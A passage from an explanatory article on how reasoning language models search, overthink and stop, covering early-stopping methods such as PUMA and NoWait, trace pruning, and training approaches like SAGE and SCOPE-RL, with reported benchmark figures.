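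Stated intention had no correlation with the first two measures and only a weak one with the third. The models mostly chose experiments close to those already in their context. They covered even less of the range than a simple method that takes the best result so far and changes one component at random. The ratings could explain part of the lack of correlation, since they vary less when nearly every trace mentions exploration. The comparison with the simple method doesn't depend on the ratings, so it is better evidence that the models explored too little.

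Suppose a model has tested one catalyst in ethanol at 60, 70 and 80 degrees. It writes in its trace that it will explore a new region, but then proposes the same catalyst in ethanol at 90 degrees. Only the temperature has changed, and other catalysts and solvents remain untested.

Akke and colleagues think the models do act on the plans they state but are bad at finding new options, because the earlier results in their context keep them close to what they have already tried. When the researchers removed those results, the models explored again. With a statistical tool that estimated each option's uncertainty, the models' choices matched their statements better but still stayed too close to earlier experiments. Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics and programming, where models that could see their earlier solutions produced new ones that were much alike.

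The statement in the trace is therefore poor evidence of exploration. It is better to count how many components of each proposal differ from the nearest earlier proposal. For written solutions, a user can compare methods instead of wording.

### Telling a bad search from a hard problem

| Sign | Likely cause | Test that separates it from ordinary difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer keeps reappearing | The model continues after finding its answer | Cut traces where the answer first becomes stable. If accuracy matches that of the full traces, the rest was unnecessary. On a problem that is still unsolved at that point, accuracy falls. |
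| A correct solution appears, but the final answer is different | Later reasoning replaced a correct answer | Sample several answers at each cut. A high success rate that later falls means the model lost the answer. A low rate throughout suggests that the problem is too hard. |
| Many attempts break off after a step or two | The model switches too early | Sample continuations from the abandoned states. If many succeed, the model left too soon. If a program finds that the states were dead ends, it was right to leave. |
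| The trace repeats some options and never tries others | The model doesn't keep track of its search | List the visited states in a standard form. On a problem that is only large, a systematic search keeps reaching new states until it runs out of tokens. |
| The conclusion depends on a step that the rules don't allow | An unsupported deduction passed the model's own checks | Correct that step and let the model continue. If it then succeeds, the error caused the failure. If it still fails, the rest of the problem is also too hard for it. |
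| The trace announces a new direction, but the next attempt is much like the last | Earlier attempts in the context limit what the model proposes | Ask again without the earlier attempts. If the proposals become more varied, the context was the cause. If they don't, the model may not know any other approach. |

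## Stopping a search and clearing its dead ends

A program can shorten a model's reasoning as it happens, without retraining the model. It can end the reasoning early, block words that often start another check, or edit the trace so that failed attempts take up less space. Most of these methods need access to the trace or to the model's token probabilities, so they mainly suit models that people run themselves. Users of commercial models can usually set only an effort level or a token limit.

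### Whether to continue

The formula given earlier for checks, with accuracy a, correction rate r and spoiling rate b, applies to any further reasoning. If a correct answer is worth V and another T tokens cost c each, continuing pays when

V × ((1 − a) × r − a × b) > c × T.

The left side is the expected change in accuracy times its value, and the right side is the penalty for the extra tokens. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) scores stopping points the same way, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for each token.

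This example uses the same rates as before, 20% for r and 2% for b, and assumes a correct answer is worth $1. At $20 per million tokens, another 2,000 tokens cost 4 cents. If the current answer has a 60% chance of being right, the gain of 6.8 percentage points is worth 6.8 cents, so the model should continue. At 80%, the gain is only 2.4 points, so the model should stop. The break-even point is a 73% chance of being right, or 89% if a correct answer is worth $10. Even with free tokens it is only 91%, because above that level continuing loses more correct answers than it gains.

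This decision depends on more than confidence in the current answer. If r is 5% instead of 20%, a model with a 60% chance of being right gains less than a cent from the same 2,000 tokens and should stop. *OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that even the best fixed confidence threshold can do far worse than the best stopping rule. The best rule compares the value of answering now with the value of continuing, including the option to stop later. That option can make continuing worth slightly more than the formula above suggests.

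Sometimes a model should give up on a problem. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, "I don't know" is worth 20 cents and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Under the rule in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model should stop and answer "I don't know" when its estimated chance of finishing with a correct answer falls below 20%.

A user can estimate r and b by truncation probing on problems with known solutions, but the averages may not fit an individual problem. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, examined 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but a few problems accounted for most of the loss.

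### Fixed budgets

A fixed budget stops a search based only on the number of tokens used. When the trace reaches the cap, a program inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. This makes the maximum length of the trace predictable, but the cap mainly affects the problems that need the most work. Suppose half the problems take 4,000 tokens and the other half take 12,000. A cap of 8,000 saves 25% of the tokens, but all of the saving comes from the harder half, where the model may have to guess.

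Graphs of accuracy against token budget can make a low cap look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues studied such graphs for six reasoning models on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Where accuracy fell at larger budgets, it fell because the set of traces still running had changed. The traces that continued kept their answers or improved them. So low accuracy among long traces is weak evidence that stopping them earlier would have helped.

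### Stopping when the answer settles

A program can look for signs that the model has finished instead of counting tokens. The procedure in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) prompts the model for a trial answer at sentence boundaries and stops after a set number of identical answers in a row. DEER stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold. Dynasor combines agreement between answers with a check on certainty.

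Min and colleagues designed a method called PUMA that also looks for repeated meaning. It works in three stages:

1. A small separate model compares each reasoning step with the one before. If their similarity score is above 0.35, PUMA treats the step as a possible place to stop.
2. The main model gives a trial answer there. PUMA measures confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which has to exceed 0.98. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 scores 0.96 and fails.
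3. At the next repetitive step, the model gives another trial answer. PUMA stops if the answer is the same and confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03.

After 50 steps, PUMA uses a backup rule. It stops if several steps in a row are repetitive and some earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

Min and colleagues compared these methods on five sets of mathematics and science problems. The table shows results for two of their five models and includes Concise CoT, which sets a word limit in the prompt.

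| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accuracy | Tokens saved | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
| Concise CoT | 50.4% | 58.6% | 54.3% | 55.5% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1% | 81.9% | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Dynasor | 45.9% | 36.6% | 79.7% | 3.0% |
| DEER | 57.9% | 21.5% | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

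Stopping based only on agreement between trial answers saved the most tokens but sharply reduced accuracy, because a model can repeat a provisional answer while it is still working. Stopping based on confidence was safer, but generating the trial answers uses tokens. On graduate-level science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model used about four times as many tokens with DEER as with full reasoning.

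PUMA saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across the five models and kept accuracy about the same. Without the repetition check, the 7-billion-parameter model saved 46.0% of its tokens, but its accuracy fell by 4.1 points. That model's apparent accuracy gain with the check is less convincing because it came entirely from the two AIME exams, which each have 30 problems but count as much in the average as the 500 problems of MATH-500. On the other three sets, its accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to two points. Min and colleagues warn that PUMA may work less well on short traces or traces that are hard to divide into steps.

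Another stopping rule is to run several branches and stop when the first one finishes. *DTS* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts three branches wherever the next token is very uncertain. On two AIME exams, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.3% to 52.0%, and the returned traces were 23% shorter. But that length doesn't include the unfinished branches, which also take computation, so the method may save waiting time without saving tokens.

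### Banning "wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent unnecessary checks by blocking the words that often introduce them. Their method, NoWait, uses a list of 17 words, including "wait", "alternatively", "but", "check" and "maybe". A program finds every token that contains one of these words, and people remove accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". During reasoning, the program gives the matching tokens that are left such low scores that the model almost never picks them. The ban has no threshold, so it applies to useful checks as well as useless ones.

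On AIME 2025, NoWait cut QwQ-32B's tokens by 31%, and accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%. It cut Qwen3-32B's tokens by 14%, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4%. Both accuracy changes are small for a 30-problem exam. Smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by imitating other models' traces, lost more than 12 percentage points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on the usual wording to start a check. On a set of hard questions about images, the method cut another model's tokens by 60% but lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%.

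*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that when words such as "wait" are blocked, models continue to check and revise their work using other words. Merely asking a model to avoid "wait" can make it use the word more often. A ban is therefore worth testing on the specific model and task.

*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the word that opens each step instead of banning a list of words. The program tries openings such as "Wait" and "So", and small trained components estimate how likely each is to lead to a correct answer and how far it advances the solution. On two small models, this shortened traces by about 22% and raised accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points. NoWait shortened them by 14% to 17% on the same tests and raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points. All the traces had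 a limit of 4,096 tokens, so part of the accuracy gain may come from more attempts finishing within it.

### The best stopping point on each trace

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a perfect stopping rule could achieve. The study used 963 questions from three AIME exams, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Six models wrote 16 traces for each question. The researchers used truncation probing, in which they cut each trace into steps of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at every cut, including a cut before any reasoning.

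A trace's best stopping point is the earliest cut at which accuracy peaks. The *overthinking ratio* is the share of thinking tokens after that point, and the accuracy loss is how far accuracy falls from there to the end. Suppose an 8,000-token trace first reaches its peak of 14 correct answers out of 16 after 2,000 tokens, and has 12 out of 16 correct at the end. Its overthinking ratio is 75%, and its accuracy loss is 12.5 percentage points.

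| Model | Accuracy with full thinking | Average thinking tokens | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.6% | 4,963 | 41.1% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.0% | 10,970 | 70.5% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.0% | 10,031 | 74.4% | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 8,548 | 66.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.2% | 7,576 | 64.8% | 9.5 |
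| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.1% | 7,598 | 68.6% | 8.9 |
| Average | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.0 |

More wasted tokens didn't mean a larger loss of accuracy. MATH-500 had the highest average overthinking ratio, 78.8%, but the smallest accuracy loss, 1.8 points. GPQA had a ratio of 61.4% and a loss of 17.0 points. Traces from the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 points in overthinking ratio. Thinking still helped overall, since the models averaged only 36% when they had to answer before any reasoning.

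Lucky answers probably inflate both the accuracy loss and the overthinking ratio, as they did in the study by Caldarella and colleagues. Suppose a model has a steady 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 30 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will have about 12 correct answers, or 75%, by chance. The measured accuracy loss would be about 25 points and the overthinking ratio more than 50%, even though continuing did no harm. Guan and colleagues found a related effect when they used only 4 answers per cut. The average overthinking ratio rose from 64.3% to 74.7%, and the accuracy loss rose from 9.0 to 11.1 points.

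Zhou and colleagues estimate that a perfect stopping rule would raise accuracy by at most 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The studies used different tests, which may explain part of the gap between them, since Guan and colleagues also found small losses on MATH-500. Still, the 9-point average is a poor guide to how much early stopping could raise accuracy in practice.

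### How far practical methods fall short

Guan and colleagues then used the known answers to find the best possible results for three kinds of stopping method. Routing selects either full thinking or no thinking before each question. A fixed budget sets one cap per question for all 16 traces. Early exit sets a separate stopping point for each trace. Full thinking scored 72.3% when the researchers repeatedly sampled answers at the end of each trace.

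| Method | Share of thinking tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget per question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit per trace | 14.2% | about 81% |

The order follows from the choices each method allows. A fixed budget can cap the trace at zero or leave it whole, so it allows every choice that routing does. Early exit can reproduce any cap. The exact values all have the bias toward lucky cuts. This bias especially favors early exit, which can pick the luckiest cut on every trace.

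The researchers tested one public method of each kind: ThinkSwitcher for routing, Predictive Scheduling for fixed budgets and ThinkBrake for early exit. ThinkBrake stops the reasoning when the end-of-thinking marker becomes nearly as likely as the most likely other token. All three fell short of the best possible results for their kind. As a rough indication of the gap, PUMA saved about 26% of tokens at roughly equal accuracy, while perfect early exit would save about 86%. The two studies used different models and problems, and PUMA's figure includes the tokens used for trial answers, which Guan and colleagues left out.

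No stopping rule can find these best points while a model is running, because that requires knowing the correct answer and the rest of the trace. Suppose 12 of 16 trial answers are 42 halfway through a trace, and 12 of 16 are 35 at the end. The model should have stopped halfway if the correct answer is 42, but it needed the second half if the correct answer is 35. These two cases look the same at the halfway point. A practical rule has to rely on signals such as confidence and repetition, which are only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

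### Deleting redundant steps

A model that still needs to reason may do better with a shorter history. In *Free()* (2026), Zheng, Ma and colleagues describe Free()LM, a system that removes parts of a trace while the model is working. Every 5,000 tokens, a program switches on a small set of extra weights that make the model look for redundant passages. The model writes the first and last words of each passage, a program deletes the text between them, and the model resumes from the shortened trace.

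The main weights don't change, but the extra weights need training. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deletions in 1,000 traces. The researchers ran eight continuations with and without each deletion and discarded suggestions that lowered accuracy, which left 6,648 training examples.

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of hard problems rose from 44.2% to 48.1%, and its average response shrank from 17,500 tokens to 13,800. The much larger Qwen3-235B improved from 69.2% to 70.5%, with responses 26% shorter. Two simpler deletion rules, which kept tokens according to how much attention they received, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.2 and 6.6 points. They also made its responses longer, because the model got stuck in loops.

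The most striking result is also the least certain. The ordinary Qwen3-235B had zero accuracy on questions where it had written more than 80,000 tokens. Deletion raised this to about 50% according to the abstract but 28% according to the conclusion, and the group contained few questions. The researchers also selected these questions by the length of the ordinary model's attempts, so a second attempt without deletion might have scored above zero too.

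Deletion cut the memory needed for the trace by 45%, but each answer took 56% longer, partly because the model had to process the remaining text again after each deletion. Deletion can also remove something the model still needs. In one example, Gemini deleted the coordinates for a geometry problem, and the model immediately worked them out again.

### Numbering the states

When a trace says "let me try something else", it may not be clear which earlier state the model is returning to. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, number every state and have the model write which one it is continuing from. For the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a trace in this style might contain:

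- From state 0, 10 − 4 = 6 gives state 1: 6, 9, 13.
- From state 1, 6 + 9 = 15 gives state 2: 13, 15.
- From state 1, 13 − 9 = 4 gives state 3: 4, 6.

Without the numbers, the model has to infer from the remaining values that the third line returns to state 1.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on the same searches in both formats, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct, short searches. They also trained the same model to score moves for an outside search that saw only one state at a time. The test puzzles were stacking blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each cell shows the share of puzzles solved and the average number of states explored.

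| Puzzle | Without state numbers | With state numbers | Outside search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97.3%, 8.3 | 100%, 7.3 | 99.8%, 8.6 |
| Grid | 94.9%, 14.8 | 100%, 14.3 | 100%, 17.0 |
| Sokoban | 85.9%, 63.5 | 89.6%, 52.8 | 99.1%, 64.1 |

Seeing the whole history was not enough for the model to solve more puzzles than the outside search. State numbers helped on all three types of puzzle, but the outside search still solved more Sokoban puzzles. One reason is that a program calculated the result of each move for the outside search, while the model had to work it out itself. When a program prevented the model from making illegal moves, its Sokoban score with state numbers rose to 98.9%.

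Numbering the states also made it easier for the model to copy the solution out of the trace. In 71% of the failed Sokoban attempts without numbers, the search had found a solution, but the model then wrote down the wrong moves. With numbers, this happened in 45% of failed attempts. The evidence comes from one very small model that learned the format in training, so asking an existing model to number its states may not help as much.

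### Recording what failed

Replacing a failed branch with a short note about it can keep the model from trying it again. *TreeSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a tree of the approaches it has tried for each sub-goal and reduces each abandoned branch to a brief description of why it failed. The agent can then compare its options without rereading its full history. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues described earlier, a summary of the failed branch kept, in three of four cases, most of the benefit of removing the branch.

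Failures can also be useful examples in training. On the grid puzzle, Kang and colleagues found that neither format produced a valid search unless the training traces included moves that ran into walls. They suggest that without these moves, the order of the search was harder for the model to learn.

A record of failures can mislead a model if it rules out more than the search tested. Suppose a model is trying to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It starts with 10 − 4 = 6, tries 6 + 9 and 6 × 9, and finds no solution. The note "10 − 4 is a dead end" would steer it away from (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. The note "from 6, 9 and 13, tried 6 + 9 and 6 × 9" would keep it from repeating those attempts without ruling out the solution. The wording matters because the ARBOR study found that a model rarely returns to a branch it has wrongly rejected.

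An agent can make the same mistake by recording that a website has no relevant information when the site timed out. A safer record includes the state, the options tried and the reason for stopping, and marks a branch as impossible only if a checker has ruled it out. If every other branch fails, the agent can return to the ones it left unfinished.

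## Training models to search

Training can change how a model searches, so its searches need less limiting or cleanup afterward. One approach trains the model to imitate written searches, and another rewards the model's own successful attempts. DeepSeek-R1's training used both.

### Imitating written searches

A model trained only on correct solutions has no examples of what to do after a wrong step. Stream of Search, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore trained a model on written records of complete searches, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier states. Conventional programs produced these records by playing Countdown with several search strategies. Searchformer, also from 2024, used records of A*, an algorithm that extends whichever path has the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining.

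Yang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, argue that such models imitate search only superficially. When a conventional program backtracks, it restores the earlier state. A language model can only write that it is going back, and the old text stays in its context. Suppose a model has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, writes 4 + 9 = 13, and then returns to the start. Only one 13 is available, but the text contains two, and the model may go on to use both. Yang and colleagues blame this leftover text for loops and for steps that continue from the wrong state.

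Their remedy is a special token that means "go back". Each training example for it contains the correct start of a solution, a wrong step and then the token. The model isn't trained to predict the wrong step, so it learns to recognize the mistake without learning to make it. When the trained model writes the token, a program deletes the wrong step and samples again from the state before it.

On Countdown, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on correct solutions solved about 29% of games in one attempt. With the new training, the model solved 68% using eight samples and one round of going back. It solved 67% when the program never went back and only discarded samples containing the token. Most of the gain therefore came from using the token as a checker, so the result is weak evidence that leftover text does harm. Feng and colleagues provide better evidence, since accuracy rose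 when they deleted abandoned branches.

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the correct paths its own searches had found. After three rounds, it solved about 80% of Countdown games in a single attempt without searching, using 34 tokens on average. They ran a similar test on 30 × 30 mazes, with the same base model and maze data for every method. Training on correct paths alone gave 50.8% accuracy. Imitating A* gave 88.1% but took almost 8,000 tokens per maze, while three rounds of training on the model's own successful paths gave 95.6% with 256 tokens. Searching can therefore help during training even if the finished model answers almost directly. Both tasks have exact checkers, which made correct paths easy to identify.

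### Why a correct answer doesn't discourage a useless branch

Imitation ties a model to the searches in its examples. Reinforcement learning can take it further, as it did for the Countdown model that came to outperform the program it had imitated. DeepSeek's method makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for its group of attempts at the same problem. It measures this with the *advantage*,

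(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to reach 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, and a correct answer earns 1.

| Attempt | Calculations | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, all needed | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | 8, including 5 in abandoned branches | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3 | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 8 | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

A and B have the same advantage. Training reinforces everything in B, including the five calculations that did not lead to the answer. If all four attempts were correct, every advantage would be zero and those calculations would stay as likely as before.

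A token limit can indirectly discourage long attempts, because an attempt that runs out of tokens gets no reward. This may be why studies disagree about whether a final-answer reward makes responses longer or shorter. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, and the model's average response on MATH-500 shrank from 5,640 tokens to 4,470. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also used a final-answer reward on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but its average response grew from 5,727 tokens to between 6,900 and 8,200, depending on the training problems.

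### Four habits

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already turns up in some successful attempts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used this to explain why the same training helped Qwen-2.5-3B much more than Llama-3.2-3B. Both models started with similarly low scores on Countdown, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

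The researchers looked for backtracking and three other behaviors in the models' text. In one of their examples, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

- Verification means checking a result, for example by noting that (30 − 25) × 4 = 20 is too low.
- Setting a sub-goal means choosing an intermediate target, such as making 8 first.
- Working backwards means starting from the goal: 32 is 8 × 4, so 25, 30 and 3 have to make 8.

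Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, but late in training it often stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it found a solution.

This comparison alone can't show that the habits caused the improvement, because the two models differ in many other ways. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown attempts that displayed chosen habits, trained Llama briefly on them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so the benefit didn't come from being shown correct solutions. Examples with an empty reasoning section, or one padded with placeholder text to the same length, left Llama at 30%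 to 35%, so extra length without the habits didn't help.

When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two. Every set of examples that contained any of these habits included backtracking, so the study can't show whether the others would be enough without it.

The researchers also tried adding the habits through more general text. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the habits appeared, and had another model rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers. Further training on 8.3 million tokens from the group with the habits let Llama match Qwen after reinforcement learning, while training on the other group led to little improvement. This is good causal evidence because the two training sets had the same format and size, but it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model playing one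 game.

### How training can reduce coverage

Training often raises a model's accuracy on single attempts while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose every problem has two routes, only one of which works. A model that picks at random solves 50% of problems in one attempt and over 99% in eight. If training makes it always pick the same route for a given problem, and that route is right for 60% of problems, its accuracy on one attempt rises to 60%. Its coverage over eight attempts falls to 60%, because every attempt at a problem takes the same route.

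In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trace this loss to training examples that make a choice without explaining it. They trained two small models to calculate the value of a variable at the end of one of two chains of equations. Solutions that began at the start of the chains had to pick one, and the examples always picked the right one without explaining why. During training, accuracy on single attempts improved, but coverage over many attempts rose and then fell. The models came to assign very high probability to their choice of chain even when it was wrong, and reordering the equations could change which chain they chose.

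Coverage stayed high when the solutions worked backwards from the target, which leaves no choice to make, and when they kept their original order but included one extra line explaining the choice. With the extra line, both models solved almost every problem within 32 attempts at the end of training. The line changed neither the problem nor the direction of the work, so this result is strong evidence that the unexplained choice caused the loss of coverage. Reinforcement learning on the same problems produced the same pattern.

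A similar problem arises when training examples mix different ways of solving problems. In another experiment, half the solutions to a set of grade-school problems were in words and half were Python programs. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model learned to favor either words or code for each new question, and coverage eventually fell. Coverage stayed nearly stable when each problem came with both kinds, even though the overall proportions were the same. Nothing in the first set of examples explained why one problem had a program and another didn't, so the model probably relied on incidental features of the wording.

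### Choosing a mode with the first word

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens when examples mix direct solutions with backtracking ones. They tested small models that DeepSeek had trained on direct solutions from DeepSeek-V3 and backtracking ones from DeepSeek-R1. When they forced the reasoning to begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the models usually wrote long traces with many checks. Openings such as "To" led to shorter, more direct traces. Across four sets of mathematics problems, changing only the opening shifted accuracy by up to 20% and length by up to 5.8 times.

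Neither mode was better for every question. When asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, an 8-billion-parameter model worked directly and answered 116, but when it had to begin with "Okay", it checked its work and got the correct answer, 146. When asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that began with "The" answered Athens, but when it began with "Okay", it rejected Athens after several paragraphs of reasoning and answered Thessaloniki. When the models could choose the mode, they tended to reason too little on the arithmetic and too much on the capitals.

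The researchers set the first word themselves, so these tests show that it affects length and accuracy. They don't show that mixed training data caused the poor choice of mode, since the researchers didn't train comparison models on only one kind of example. To reduce the risk, developers could include both kinds of solution for the same problem, or state in each example why the problem needs a check or a direct answer.

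In two other small models, choosing the first token at random from the eight most likely restored much of the coverage that training had removed. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this works better than making all the sampling more random, but the difference nearly disappeared late in training. After eight passes through the training data, one model solved 73% of problems within eight attempts with varied first tokens, and 72% with a higher sampling temperature for every token.

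### Rewarding short answers

The simplest way to discourage useless branches is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each token or step. Suppose each calculation in a correct attempt lowers the reward by 0.02. Attempts A and B in the earlier example then receive rewards of 0.94 and 0.84, and their advantages become 1.11 and 0.88. Training still makes both more likely, but favors A.

The penalty matters much more on an easy problem, where every attempt is correct. If one of four attempts takes three calculations and the others take eight, the short one has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same values, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. On problems the model always solves, training therefore rewards only brevity, even when the penalty is tiny. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers and no attempt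 solves the problem, training favors the attempt that stops earliest.

Huang and colleagues compared several existing methods for shortening reasoning. LC-R1, which penalizes length, shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 by 46%, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.3%. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the model's responses were 41% shorter and accuracy fell from 37.1% to 35.7%.

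### Rewarding better paths

SCOPE-RL changes the reward in two stages. The first is for hard problems, where every attempt may fail and the model then learns nothing, even from an attempt that was nearly right. If fewer than four of eight attempts succeed, the model gets the problem again with a list of sub-questions leading up to it. Half of the reward is proportional to the number of sub-questions it answers correctly before its first mistake. The model earns the other half only if every answer is right. With four sub-questions, a model that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25.

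The second stage returns to the original problems. A wrong answer earns nothing, so brevity can't make up for an error. For a correct answer, another model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error, and the reward is

S × P × 1 / (1 + α ln(N + 1)),

where S is the share of useful steps, P is a factor that falls as low-value steps increase, N is the number of steps and α sets how much length matters. Suppose α is 0.1, P is 1 minus half the share of low-value steps, and the judge counts abandoned calculations as redundant. Attempt A then earns 0.88 and attempt B earns 0.21, although both are correct.

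Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on 2,400 problems from each of two collections, DAPO-Math and Big-Math. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and the average number of tokens.

| Training | DAPO-Math accuracy | Tokens | Big-Math accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 5,727 | 40.5% | 5,727 |
| Final-answer reward | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
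| SCOPE-RL, first stage | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
| SCOPE-RL, both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

The paper's token reductions of 16.2% and 27.1% are relative to training with a final-answer reward. SCOPE-RL's responses were slightly longer than the original model's but much more often correct. Most of the accuracy gain came from the sub-questions. The reward for better paths added 0.5 points and cut tokens by 16% on DAPO-Math, and added 2.4 points and cut tokens by 4% on Big-Math.

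Rewarding the path risks penalizing useful exploration, because the judge has the finished trace, which shows which branch worked, while the model had to choose without that information. A failed branch may have been a sensible attempt, or the only way to rule out an option. Since "reversion" is one of the penalized labels, the reward may also weaken the backtracking that helped Llama learn. The results don't show such harm on average, but puzzles with many dead ends would test for it better than these exams.

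### Savings on harder problems

Huang and colleagues, at Beihang University and ByteDance, change which attempts the model learns from without changing the reward. Their method, SAGE, extends several partial traces one step at a time, keeps those with the highest average probability per token under the model, and accepts a trace when the model ends its thinking. Traces chosen this way tend to be short and correct. In an early version of the search, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 92 of 100 MATH-500 problems using about 2,600 tokens each. With ordinary sampling, it solved 84 using about 3,400 tokens each. During reinforcement learning, SAGE supplies two of the eight attempts at each problem, and the model gradually adopts their style, so it needs no special search when it answers after training. Adding SAGE raised the smallest model's training time from 27.1 to 30.2 hours.

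The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports an average of 2.1% higher scores with 44.1% fewer tokens. The effect varied considerably between models. The table shows accuracy and average response length before and after SAGE training, which used the same reinforcement learning method as DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
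|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2% → 84.8% | 4,882 → 2,915 | 20.9% → 26.5% | 11,669 → 7,479 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 86.0% → 88.8% | 3,805 → 3,117 | 25.4% → 27.2% | 9,310 → 7,704 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6% → 93.0% | 3,871 → 2,141 | 37.1% → 38.0% | 12,540 → 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.4% → 95.0% | 5,640 → 3,015 | 67.3% → 66.6% | 18,342 → 10,052 |

The percentage savings were about as large on AIME 2025 as on the much easier MATH-500. Before training, the models' AIME responses averaged more than the roughly 8,000 tokens that training allowed, so the savings extended to problems that needed longer responses than the models could produce in training. Accuracy held up less well for the strongest model, Qwen3-8B. A variant that shortened its AIME responses further, to 9,183 tokens, lowered its accuracy to 66.0%. The drop is small for a 30-problem exam, but there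 is no sign of a gain. The Decoder reports no loss of accuracy at that length, which doesn't match the paper's table.

Under the same token limit, ordinary reinforcement learning without SAGE achieved a little over half of the total reduction, cutting Qwen3-8B's AIME responses to 13,981 tokens.

These results don't fully settle whether the savings hold on problems harder than those in training. The roughly 20,000 training problems covered a wide range of difficulty, and some may have been as hard as AIME problems. A stricter test would hold back the hardest problems, train on the rest, and then measure accuracy and response length on the problems held back.

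### Search that is not written out

Some models can change their answer several times before writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such model, Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters. It passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before producing each token. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, its output layers can turn the state after any pass into probabilities for the next token. Cui and Ye used these probabilities to track the model's most probable answer over 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions.

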